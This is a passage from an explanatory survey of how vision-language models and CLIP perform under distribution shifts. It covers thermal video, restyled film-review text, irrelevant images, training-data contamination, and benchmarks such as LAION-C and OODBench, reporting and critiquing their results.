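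The seven models found between 30.2% and 51.8% of the 199 interactions in the thermal video, even when Hu and Chen ignored the timing. All seven did better with the ordinary video, where they found 59% more interactions on average. At that rate, a model that found 40% in thermal video would find about 64% in ordinary video, so the task was hard even without the thermal sensor. For five of the seven models, the reported times were about equally accurate in both kinds of video, which suggests that the main difficulty with thermal video was recognising what was happening.

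This comparison keeps the task the same, but it can't show whether errors come from an unfamiliar appearance or from missing information. A stool at room temperature may barely show up against a floor at the same temperature, and then even a model trained only on thermal video would struggle. Asking people to do the task with both kinds of video would help to distinguish these causes.

Hu and Chen also used 865 thermal clips of single actions, each with 20 options, so guessing would score 5%. Qwen3.6-27B did best, with 52.3%, but it was right on only 16.7% of clips of coughing, sneezing and yawning. Models often mistook coughing for touching the face and staggering for walking, errors that could be serious in a care robot. In 51% to 61% of each model's errors, the model chose another action of the same broad type. The thermal sensor may not have caused these mix-ups, since the wrong options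 were deliberately similar to the right one, and a cough can look like a hand moving to the face in any video. These clips had no ordinary video for comparison.

Recolouring 293 grey clips with a rainbow colormap lowered one model's accuracy by 2.0 points and raised another's by 0.3. These changes are small, but accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as happened with the medical images.

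The models did use what was in the video. In a separate test, Hu and Chen swapped the clip for one of the same person doing something else, and two of the models' accuracy at choosing the right interaction fell by over 50 points. Playing the clip backwards or shuffling parts of it made no reliable difference, so the models seem to rely more on posture and contact with objects than on the order of movements.

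Large movements are easier to recognise. Junca and Junca asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, whether someone had fallen in thermal clips of only 32 × 24 pixels. The model detected 69% of staged falls by people whose clips the researchers had set aside for testing. It raised no false alarms on 499 other clips, including some of people lying on the floor and getting up. A cautious prompt helped prevent false alarms but also caused some of the misses.

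### Knowing when not to answer

A robot should report when it can't tell what someone is doing. Hu and Chen added the option "None of the listed actions / Cannot determine from the video" to the 20 actions and told the models when to use it. They asked each question twice, once with the right action on the list and once with another wrong action in its place. The table shows how often each model chose the extra option and, when the right action was listed, how often its other answers were right.

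| Model | Declined, right action missing | Declined, right action listed | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.7% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.1% | 2.8% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.0% | 14.1% | 49.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.1% | 7.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 31.2% | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 98.5% | 96.8% | 67.9% |

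Every model declined more often when the right action was missing, but by at most 18 points. The differences between models are far larger, so how often a model declines depends mostly on the model and only a little on whether the right action was among the options. RoboBrain2.5, a model built for robots, has the best score for declining correctly, but it would be useless in practice because it answered only 28 of the 865 questions that had a right answer. Without the option to decline, it got 36.8% of those 865 questions right.

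Declining can be reasonable even when the right action is on the list, since a model may not recognise it. But if that is why it declines, the answers it does give should be much more reliable. Qwen3.5-4B declined half of these questions and got 55.0% of the rest right, compared with 42.9% when it had to answer everything. That is some improvement, but it was still wrong on nearly half of the clips it answered.

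## What happens when the text is written in an unusual style?

The tests described so far used questions in plain modern English, even when the pictures were strange. People also write with typos, in dialect or in old-fashioned prose. MultiTrust's text task covers some of this by having a model classify restyled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

### Film reviews in biblical prose

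*DecodingTrust* (2023), which tests the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, takes 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and makes ten altered versions of each.

Two of the versions change individual words. One adds misspellings and extra spaces, and the other swaps in Shakespearean words, so that "do" becomes "doth". For the other eight, a program rewrote the whole sentence as a tweet or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. Each style has two versions. In one, the program always picked the most probable next word. In the other, it sometimes picked a less probable word, and the result is closer to the target style but further from the original sentence.

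The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model classified correctly. The last four rows use the freer versions.

| Sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7 | 94.4 |
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 87.4 | 93.8 |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| Tweet | 81.0 | 90.6 |
| Shakespeare | 64.6 | 83.1 |
| Bible | 63.1 | 83.1 |
| Romantic poetry | 69.3 | 85.8 |

Misspellings had little effect, with GPT-4 getting only five more of the 872 sentences wrong. Rewriting the whole sentence lowered accuracy much more, especially when the rewriting program strayed further from the original. GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% on the Shakespearean version that stayed closer to the original and 64.6% on the freer one, compared with about 50% for guessing.

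Errors by the rewriting program may have caused some of this loss. A review that calls a film "never dull" could come out vaguer, or even with the opposite meaning, while its label stays the same. GPT-4 lost about 4 points even on tweets, which are a common style on the internet. But rewriting errors should lower both models' scores by about the same amount. On the freer Bible version, GPT-4 lost 11.2 points and GPT-3.5 lost 25.6, so these errors can explain less than half of GPT-3.5's loss.

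Adding eight labelled reviews in ordinary English to the prompt also raised GPT-3.5's score on the freer Shakespearean rewrite from 64.6 to 67.7, and eight in Shakespearean style raised it to 74.2. Examples can't restore a meaning that the rewriting removed, so GPT-3.5 must have been misreading some sentences that were still clear enough to classify.

Both models are old, and newer work on vision-language models mostly tests plainer changes in wording. *aiXamine* (2025) uses the same kinds of restyled SST-2 sentences, but it tests language models. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often fail after a harmless rephrasing. *DialectGen* (2025) covers dialects, but it tests models that generate images and video rather than answer questions about them. Dialects lowered their performance by up to 38.6% for images and 48.2%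 for video.

### Adding a picture to the review

For MultiTrust, Zhang and colleagues took 100 sentences in each of the ten styles. They gave the models each sentence on its own, with a related picture, and with an irrelevant one. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made the related pictures from the original sentences. The irrelevant ones came from a set of 30, made up of ten natural images, ten images of random noise and ten plain colours.

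The researchers conclude that models generally do well on text in unusual styles. InstructBLIP had the highest average, 91.7%, which they credit to its language model, FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5's developers had tuned it on many standard language tasks, so its training may have been closer to classifying reviews than the other models' training was.

However, the results don't show how much the style lowered the scores. *DecodingTrust* tested the original sentences as a baseline, but MultiTrust apparently didn't. Ten styles, 100 sentences and three picture conditions would account for all 3,000 of its items, leaving none for the originals. InstructBLIP might have scored 92% or 97% on the same reviews in plain English.

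The effect of the pictures is easier to measure because the sentences stay the same. With an irrelevant natural image, InternLM-XC fell 27.9 points, ShareGPT4V fell 20.7, and two versions of MiniGPT-4 fell about 17 each. Noise and plain colours generally caused smaller drops.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that natural images may draw a model's attention away from the text, but they didn't measure attention in this task. The drop in scores could also come from the keyword scoring, which penalises answers in the wrong form as well as wrong answers. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the reviews correctly without a picture. With a picture, it describes the picture instead 30% of the time and classifies the remaining reviews as well as before. Its score falls 27 points, to 0.7 × 90% = 63%, even though it judges the reviews no worse.

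Something like this probably happened in some cases. The researchers note that models sometimes described the added image instead of doing the text task. They also mention that InternLM-XC, whose performance dropped the most here, produced odd output in a different task with photographs of people. A stricter prompt might fix a model that is distracted in the sense that it describes the picture, but it wouldn't help one that misjudges the review.

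Counting the answers that contain neither "positive" nor "negative" would separate the two problems. *DecodingTrust* reports such a count for a related test that uses text altered to fool models. In that test, GPT-4 often called a sentence neutral, which wasn't one of the options.

Irrelevant pictures can also help. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with text altered to fool models, CogVLM did better with every kind of picture than with none. They suggest that its design, which mixes image and text information at many stages, may work poorly when there is only text.

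### Newer tests with irrelevant images

Large losses also appear in more recent work. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added screenshots of unrelated apps to multiple-choice questions that need no image. (This is not the Cai who led BenchLMM.) Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 85.9% to 69.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 69.3% to 57.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

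Screenshots seem especially harmful. They lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on OpenBookQA from 62.4% to 50.2%. The other images were unrelated real pictures and blank black or white canvases, and the worst of these lowered the score only to 56.4%. This may be because screenshots contain words, which a model can mistake for part of the question.

*MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) found much smaller effects in seven open models. It took questions that a model answered correctly from the text alone and measured how often adding an irrelevant image made the model switch to a wrong answer. On exam-style reading questions, this happened 0.7% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.8% of the time for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the other five models in between. Models that were less accurate without the image tended to be easier to distract. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly from the text alone,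 compared with 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The same Qwen model therefore lost about 17 points in one test and was almost unaffected in the other. The tests use different images and different kinds of questions. A reading passage contains the answer, while OpenBookQA and MMLU rely more on remembered facts. The scoring may also matter, because Zhou and colleagues count whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a model can't lose points by answering in the wrong form. This makes their test better evidence of whether an image changes a model's judgement, and ordinary web pictures rarely did.

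### Changing the picture and the wording together

If an unfamiliar picture costs a model 5 points and unusual wording costs another 5, the two together might cost 10, or more if each makes the other harder to interpret. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, derived a mathematical limit on the combined loss. They start from mutual information, which measures how strongly answers depend on questions:

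I = E[ log( P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) ) ],

where x is the image and question together, y is the answer and E is the average over the data. It is zero when the answers are unrelated to the questions.

Mutual information varies between subjects for reasons unrelated to the model. Medical answers, for example, may use a narrower vocabulary than answers about everyday scenes. Oh's team therefore subtracts the value for the reference answers and calls the result effective mutual information:

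EMI = I(model's answers) − I(reference answers).

Suppose a model's answers have a mutual information of 2.0 on everyday pictures and 1.0 on medical ones, and the reference answers have 2.2 and 1.1. The EMI is −0.2 on everyday pictures and −0.1 on medical ones, so by this measure the model does no worse on the medical pictures.

The main theorem limits how far EMI can fall between ordinary data and shifted data. Its simpler form is

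fall in EMI ≤ H(√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4).

D_image and D_text are Jensen-Shannon divergences, which are zero for identical distributions, and they measure how much the images and the texts have changed. H depends on how varied the answers to a single question can be, and Δ depends on how far the model's answers as a whole differ from the reference answers. The changes in image and text each add a term to the limit.

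The limit is loose, since a Δ of 0.0001 adds 0.8 to it. The simpler form also assumes that the mix of questions for each image and the mix of images for each question stay the same. If any image can appear with any question, this means that neither the overall mix of images nor the overall mix of questions can change. A general form of the theorem drops this assumption but needs more terms.

EMI also measures how closely answers depend on questions, not whether the answers are right, so a model that always swapped "positive" and "negative" would have the same EMI as a perfect one.

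Oh and colleagues tested four LLaVA models under 61 shifts, which included blurred or frosted images, harder images, typos, replaced words and translations into six languages, but no literary styles. Performance fell further as the shifts grew, and shifting both image and text lowered it more than shifting either alone. The correlation between the calculated limit and the estimated fall in EMI was 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones, so the limit roughly predicts which shifts will reduce performance most.

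Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested typing errors and damaged images in more detail. They took 1,500 questions about photographs and altered the photographs with five kinds of damage, such as blur, and the wording with five kinds of noise, such as typos and digits in place of letters. They applied each kind at four strengths, giving 40 single changes and 400 combinations per question. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning.

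| Model | Nothing changed | Image or text changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 38.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 | 69.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.6 | 74.3 | 73.0 |

On average, the losses are small, and the loss from changing both image and text equals the loss from an image change plus the loss from a text change. Qwen3-VL lost an average of 1.3 points from a single change and 2.6 from a combination. The other three models follow the same pattern to within about 0.1 points. LLaVA-1.5 was more sensitive to the text changes and Qwen2.5-VL to the image changes, while Qwen3-VL was about equally sensitive to both.

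Models can still get some questions wrong only when both the image and the text change. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" to one question when the image was slightly blurred, and again when the text contained wrong characters, but it answered "brown" when both were altered. Of the questions that the Qwen models got right under all 40 single changes, Qwen2.5-VL failed 29% and Qwen3-VL failed 26% under at least one combination.

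Those percentages are high partly because each question had 400 chances to fail. Fewer than 0.6% of the answers to the combinations were wrong. Most failures were genuine, though. About 90% recurred when Wan and Wang ran the same inputs again, and they upheld 57 of the 71 failures they reviewed manually. Testing only the most severe damage would miss many failures, because 11% to 14% of the questions that also passed every combination at full strength failed at a weaker strength.

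## Were the test images really new to the models?

In MultiTrust, vision-language models named the main object in about 90% of sketches. They may have learned what a dog looks like from photographs and then recognised it in a drawing, or they may have learned from thousands of drawn dogs, which are easy to find on the web. A good score on sketches suggests good scores on rarer kinds of image only if the models generalised from photographs.

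Outsiders can't be sure whether the test images were new to commercial models, because they can't see the training data. But they can train their own versions of CLIP on images they choose. Much of this work uses LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. To classify a picture with CLIP, researchers write a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and pick the one whose vector is closest to the picture's.

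### Better than expected on sketches

Models that recognise more objects in photographs usually recognise more in sketches too. Effective robustness, which Mao's team used for COCO-O, allows for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on unusual images exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of baseline models. For CLIP, the baselines are classifiers trained only on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs with very few drawings.

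One CLIP model, for example, classified 68.3% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The line predicts that a model with that accuracy would get about 14% right on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the same categories. The CLIP model got 44.8%, so its effective robustness is about 31 points. Its robustness drop is about 24 points, much smaller than the 54 points that the line predicts.

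Effective robustness doesn't show where the extra accuracy comes from. A model that had memorised every test sketch would score extremely well on it.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked whether CLIP is accurate on sketches because its training data includes images that closely resemble the test images. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in CLIP's training set, LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate, but only 35% of those least similar to its training data.

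This pattern doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because sketches drawn in a typical way may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web. The team therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again from scratch.

They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing their vectors from a CLIP encoder. For each test image t, they found the most similar image z in ImageNet's training set, and then removed every LAION image x that was more similar:

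remove x if s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z).

Suppose a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest match in ImageNet. A LAION sketch of a similar dog, with a similarity of 0.8 to the test sketch, is removed because it exceeds 0.6, while a sketch of a teapot, at 0.4, is kept.

The team started with about 200 million LAION images, left after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8% in the retrained model, which is the one in the example above, while accuracy on ImageNet's photographs hardly changed. When the team removed the 12.4 million images that were too similar to any of six test sets, accuracy on the sketches was 44.1%.

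The similar images therefore explain only about 5 of the roughly 36 points by which the original model beat the baseline. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the size and diversity of its training data to learn features that generalise. They pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects were still in the data, so they had not tested CLIP on an entirely new style.

### Removing the whole style

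Largely the same team ran that test a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studied domain contamination, which occurs when the training data already contains the style that a test treats as new. A training set can be contaminated even if none of its images resembles any particular test image.

To remove a style from 200 million images, the researchers needed a program that could recognise it. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from the test sets by hand. An image counted as natural if it had fine textures, as photographs do, and as stylised if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases went into a third group. The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the images classified with high confidence,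 which were 57 million natural images and 16 million stylised ones.

The researchers then trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on five natural and seven stylised test sets, after they removed test images that belonged to the wrong group.

| Training images | Natural test images | Stylised test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
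| Natural, with 13 million replaced by stylised | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on stylised test images when its training set contained no stylised images. Its accuracy on natural images didn't suffer, so the training set wasn't worse overall. Replacing 13 million natural images with stylised ones closed the whole gap and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The relative loss on stylised images was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs didn't reduce it.

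Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On unusual photographs, such as objects in odd positions, the model trained only on natural images was about as far above the ImageNet baseline as the other CLIP models, but on stylised images it was far below them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe its generalisation as similar to that of ImageNet-trained models.

The full effect may be slightly larger. When the team tested the natural-image classifier on LAION pictures it had not been trained on, 95% of the images it labelled natural were natural. Up to about 3 million of the 57 million training images may therefore have been something else, including drawings. Impurities in the stylised test sets also hid part of the problem. Before the researchers cleaned these sets, the model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on them, partly because they contained ordinary photographs.

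### Why both results can be right

The 2023 and 2024 measurements don't conflict, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. Removing near-copies leaves most of the stylised images in the training data. Using their classifiers, the 2024 researchers found that at least 7.9% of the images in the 2023 training data (about 16 million) were stylised before the removal, and at least 6.4% (about 12 million) afterwards. The 2023 rule had therefore removed only about a quarter of the clearly stylised images.

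The rule leaves so many images in the training data because similarity depends on what a picture shows as well as how it looks. A photograph of a dog can be more similar to a sketch of a dog than a sketch of a teapot is. The teapot sketch then stays in the training data, and CLIP can still learn from it how outlines and shading represent real things.

CLIP therefore doesn't need training images that closely resemble the test sketches, but it does need some stylised images. The 2024 result undermines the team's 2023 explanation. If the training set's size and diversity alone produced features that generalise to any style, a model trained on 57 million varied photographs should have done better on drawings.

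### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

If CLIP has learned from photographs of cats and dogs and from sketches of cats, it might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it has learned about dogs with what it has learned about sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller training sets that they could control more closely. They began with captioned photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, which contains clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles of the same set of categories.

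The table shows accuracy on the same test sketches after different kinds of training. Only the training in the last row included other sketches of the test categories. A "possible answer" is any category the model could choose during the test.

| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and sketches of other possible answers | 19.2 |
| Photographs and all other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
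| All styles, with sketches of other possible answers | 28.1 |
| All styles, with sketches only of things that aren't possible answers | 36.9 |
| All styles, with sketches of the tested categories too | 44.3 |

The team raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points by adding DomainNet clip art, paintings and the other styles, but no sketches. A model can therefore do fairly well on a new style if it has learned from related ones. This fits the 2024 experiment, where the researchers removed every stylised image at once, so CLIP had no related style to learn from.

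Adding sketches of other possible answers lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If the training sketches include cats but no dogs, the model can learn that sketches show only the categories it has seen sketched, and it will then call a sketched dog a cat. When the team instead used sketches of things that weren't possible answers, this shortcut no longer worked, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, ImageNet-Sketch, so they may have helped in other ways too.

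The approach failed on doodles. A model trained on every style got 50.7% of doodles right in categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% in categories it had seen only in other styles. Kempf's team first suspected the captions, some of which named the style, but removing the style names didn't help. They then found that the network shared fewer neurons between doodles and other styles than among the other styles. It may therefore have been unable to use what it had learned about dogs from photographs and paintings when it processed a doodle of a dog.

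Kempf and colleagues suggest that combining familiar objects with a familiar style also explains why CLIP did so well in the 2023 experiment. The results of the two experiments are consistent with this. In 2023, CLIP kept 89% of its accuracy on sketches after the team removed the most similar training images. In Kempf's experiment, the model's 36.9% accuracy was 83% of what it reached when its training data included sketches of the tested categories. But the 2023 training set was at least 20 times as large, so the similar proportions could be a coincidence.

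### What this implies for conversational models

A vision-language model that reuses CLIP's encoder inherits whatever the encoder learned from drawings. The argument is less direct for models with other encoders. Both teams cite earlier experiments in which effective robustness depended mainly on the training data and very little on the network's design or training objective. Kempf and colleagues also got consistent results with other vision encoders and with SigLIP's training objective.

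So if a model learned from web images, its high scores on sketches, cartoons and paintings are probably due largely to having seen such images before. Zhang and colleagues suspected this when discussing MultiTrust's results. The scores are still useful to anyone who wants a model to read cartoons, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar kind of image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same to hold for other types of image, although they compared only natural and stylised ones.

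The size of the effect may be quite different in conversational models. Nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can remove the sketches from its training data and retrain it. Effective robustness is also hard to calculate, since it requires both comparable tests on ordinary and shifted images and baseline models trained only on photographs.

CLIP's accuracy also depends on whether an image's vector is near the right caption's vector. Even when it isn't, the vectors for sketched dogs and sketched cats may still differ, and a language model could learn to tell them apart. Something similar seems to have happened with baggage X-rays, where Wen and colleagues more than doubled a model's score for naming objects without changing its vision encoder. The CLIP experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly a conversational model would do on a style its encoder had never seen, at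 least if the model was later trained on that style.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can make images that are unlikely to be in it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made *LAION-C* to replace ImageNet-C, an older test with blur, noise, bad weather and compression. Those distortions were new to models trained only on ImageNet, but Li's team easily found similar images in LAION by searching for the names of the distortions.

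They designed six distortions of their own:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, slightly bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
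- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the squares in a grid, in a checkerboard pattern.

Each distortion has five strengths. The team applied them to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and tools, which makes 131,040 images. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time.

The LAION-C paper gives three reasons to think that its images are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's. The first is the search, and the second is that models scored much lower on LAION-C. The third is a standard measure of the distance between collections of images, calculated from CLIP's vectors. By this measure, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

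The distance is the best of the three checks. Low scores could just mean that the new distortions hide more of the object. None of the checks shows that the distortions are absent from the web, and some of the distortions probably do appear there. People make photo mosaics and glitch art for fun, and Li's team based its glitch effect on a program that anyone can download.

A distortion could also destroy so much of an image that no model could classify it. To check this, the team trained a large image classifier on more than 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on average, and from 19% to 90% on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information for a model to classify them, though people may not be able to use it.

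### Models and people on LAION-C

The team tested 58 image classifiers and two leading vision-language models of 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen students also took the test in a laboratory. EVA-G scored highest among the classifiers.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
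| Glitched | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average of all six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar images, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. Both vision-language models beat the average person overall, and GPT-4o scored within about a point of the best person.

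The comparison is a little unfair to people. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer. Each person also saw only two of the six distortions, so "best person" combines the best result on each distortion from about six people, while EVA-G is the best of 58 classifiers.

Models may also get the right answer without recognising the object. At full strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of it. A model that can make out some water in the gaps might guess "boat" or "fish", and Li's team believe the classifiers do use the background this way. People and models also tend to fail on different images. Cohen's kappa for the agreement between their errors was never much above 0.4. GPT-4o sometimes described the small pictures in a mosaic instead of the large one. It called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

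Some of the distortions may not have been very new to EVA-G. It learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which is good practice for recognising objects partly covered by stickers and shapes. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain why some models do so well on covered objects.

Even so, ResNet-50, an older classifier trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%, so the newer models are much better at handling distortions that were rare or absent in their training data. That seems to contradict the 2024 experiment, where CLIP did badly on styles missing from its training data. A likely explanation is that a distorted photograph often still contains pieces of the original. The checkerboard, shapes and stickers leave small areas of real fur or metal visible, and models had their largest lead over people on these distortions. A sketch has no such areas. Good results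 on LAION-C therefore don't show that a model would cope with an unfamiliar drawing style, let alone a new sensor.

### Objects that CLIP fails to match

For *OODBench*, Lin and colleagues instead searched ordinary photographs for objects that models tend to overlook because the objects have little to do with the main subject or look unusual for their kind. The photographs come from two general collections, COCO and LVIS, and two sets of driving scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes.

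The team used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to select the objects. Each gave a score S(x, c) for how well the name of an object, c, matched the image x. The rule flags an object that is really in the picture if

S(x, c) < 0.05, or S(x, c) < S(x, c′) for some other name c′.

A model flags an object if the object's name gets a very low score or if another name, c′, fits better. Objects flagged by both models go into the hard set, and those flagged by only one go into the simple set. The ordinary set contains randomly chosen objects that neither model flagged. People then checked samples of the selection. If c′ can name something else in the picture, the second condition would flag every object except the most prominent one, since only one name can rank first.

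The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 on the simple set and 18,000 on the hard one. Each object has two questions, one about whether it is in the image and one about whether it is absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The table shows accuracy for six of the ten models, nearly all from 2024.

| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
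| Gemini 1.5 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

All six models dropped by more than 20 points from the ordinary set to the hard set. When the right answer was "yes", GPT-4o gave it 95.7% of the time on the ordinary set and 71.0% on the hard set, while LLaVA-NeXT fell from 84.3% to 41.5%. These errors are missed objects, and in a driving scene a missed object could be a pedestrian.

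### How much of the drop comes from the selection?

Lin's team chose objects that two models had failed on, which would lower other models' scores even if nothing in the pictures was new. Suppose one object in five is tiny or half hidden, and every model gets 95% of the easy objects right and 55% of the difficult ones. On a random sample, each model would score 87%. If two models sort the objects perfectly into easy and difficult, a third will score 95% on the easy set and 55% on the difficult one, a 40-point drop with no change in how familiar the objects are. The team also removed the chosen objects from OODBench's ordinary set, which would raise scores there and widen the gap.

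The choice to select objects using two models probably also made the drop larger. Lin and colleagues tried one, two, three and four models. They settled on two because most of the models they tested scored lowest on the objects that two models had picked, which they took as a sign that these objects were closest to being out of distribution.

They offer several pieces of evidence that the objects are more than difficult. In one test, they replaced CLIP and then BLIP-2 with other image-text models and selected the COCO objects again. The accuracy of the four models they tested changed by at most 2.2 points. LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP's encoder, also lost less on the hard set than GPT-4o or Gemini did. The drop is therefore not due to a peculiarity of CLIP. But they still selected objects that the replacement models failed on, so the objects may only be difficult.

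Lin and colleagues also looked at actual training data, which is more relevant. They found 50 open models that had used COCO and whose developers list their training data. They applied the selection rule to COCO's training photographs and checked whether any of the text paired with a photograph in a model's training data mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they were confident that the text mentioned at most 5% of the flagged objects. They then showed that the flagged objects in COCO's training photographs were statistically similar to those in the test photographs.

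This is good evidence that captions and training questions tend to skip the kind of object that OODBench selects. It doesn't show that the models had few chances to learn about such objects, because even if one caption leaves out a chair, thousands of others mention one. The result would be more informative if it could be compared with the same percentage for the ordinary set. The 50 models also aren't independent, since many are different sizes of the same model, trained on much the same data.

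For another comparison, the team used an object detector to find 2,641 objects that are hard in a more conventional way, because the detector was unsure of them. Only 206 of these were among the 5,079 objects from COCO in the full hard set, about 4% of that set. The two sets also troubled different models:

| Model | Drop on OODBench's hard set (COCO only) | Drop on the detector's hard objects |
|---|---|---|
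| Gemini 1.5 | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 15.5 | 33.2 |

Losses on OODBench also varied less across the nine models, from 12 to 28 points, compared with 6 to 33 on the detector's objects. Lin and colleagues conclude that their objects are out of distribution rather than hard. The results show that the two sets are hard for different reasons, but not that the OODBench objects are new to the models, since familiar objects can also be hard in many ways.

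For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data is secret, the argument is circular. The team infers that the objects were out of distribution for these two models because their scores fell about as much as those of two open models. Any set of difficult questions could produce a similar drop.

Testing people on the same questions would help measure the effect of the selection. If people also scored 10 points lower on the hard set than on the ordinary one, about 10 points of the models' drop would probably come from tiny, hidden or wrongly labelled objects.

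## Which visual features do models rely on?

A sketch of an elephant lacks the grey, wrinkled skin seen in a photograph, has lines instead of shading, and usually has no background. If a model calls the sketch a dog, any of these differences could be the cause. A lower score on sketches therefore doesn't show which feature the model relies on.

*BareBones* (2026) reports that vision-language models score far lower on silhouettes than on the original colour pictures, and attributes the gap to over-reliance on texture. But a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every line inside the outline, and the benchmark shrinks its silhouettes to at most 200 pixels, so missing texture may not explain the whole gap.

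Researchers can separate these causes with controlled images. They either remove one feature at a time or make an image in which two features suggest different answers and check which one the model follows.

### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of the second kind. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but the team noted that classifiers tend to do badly after any large change in how images look.

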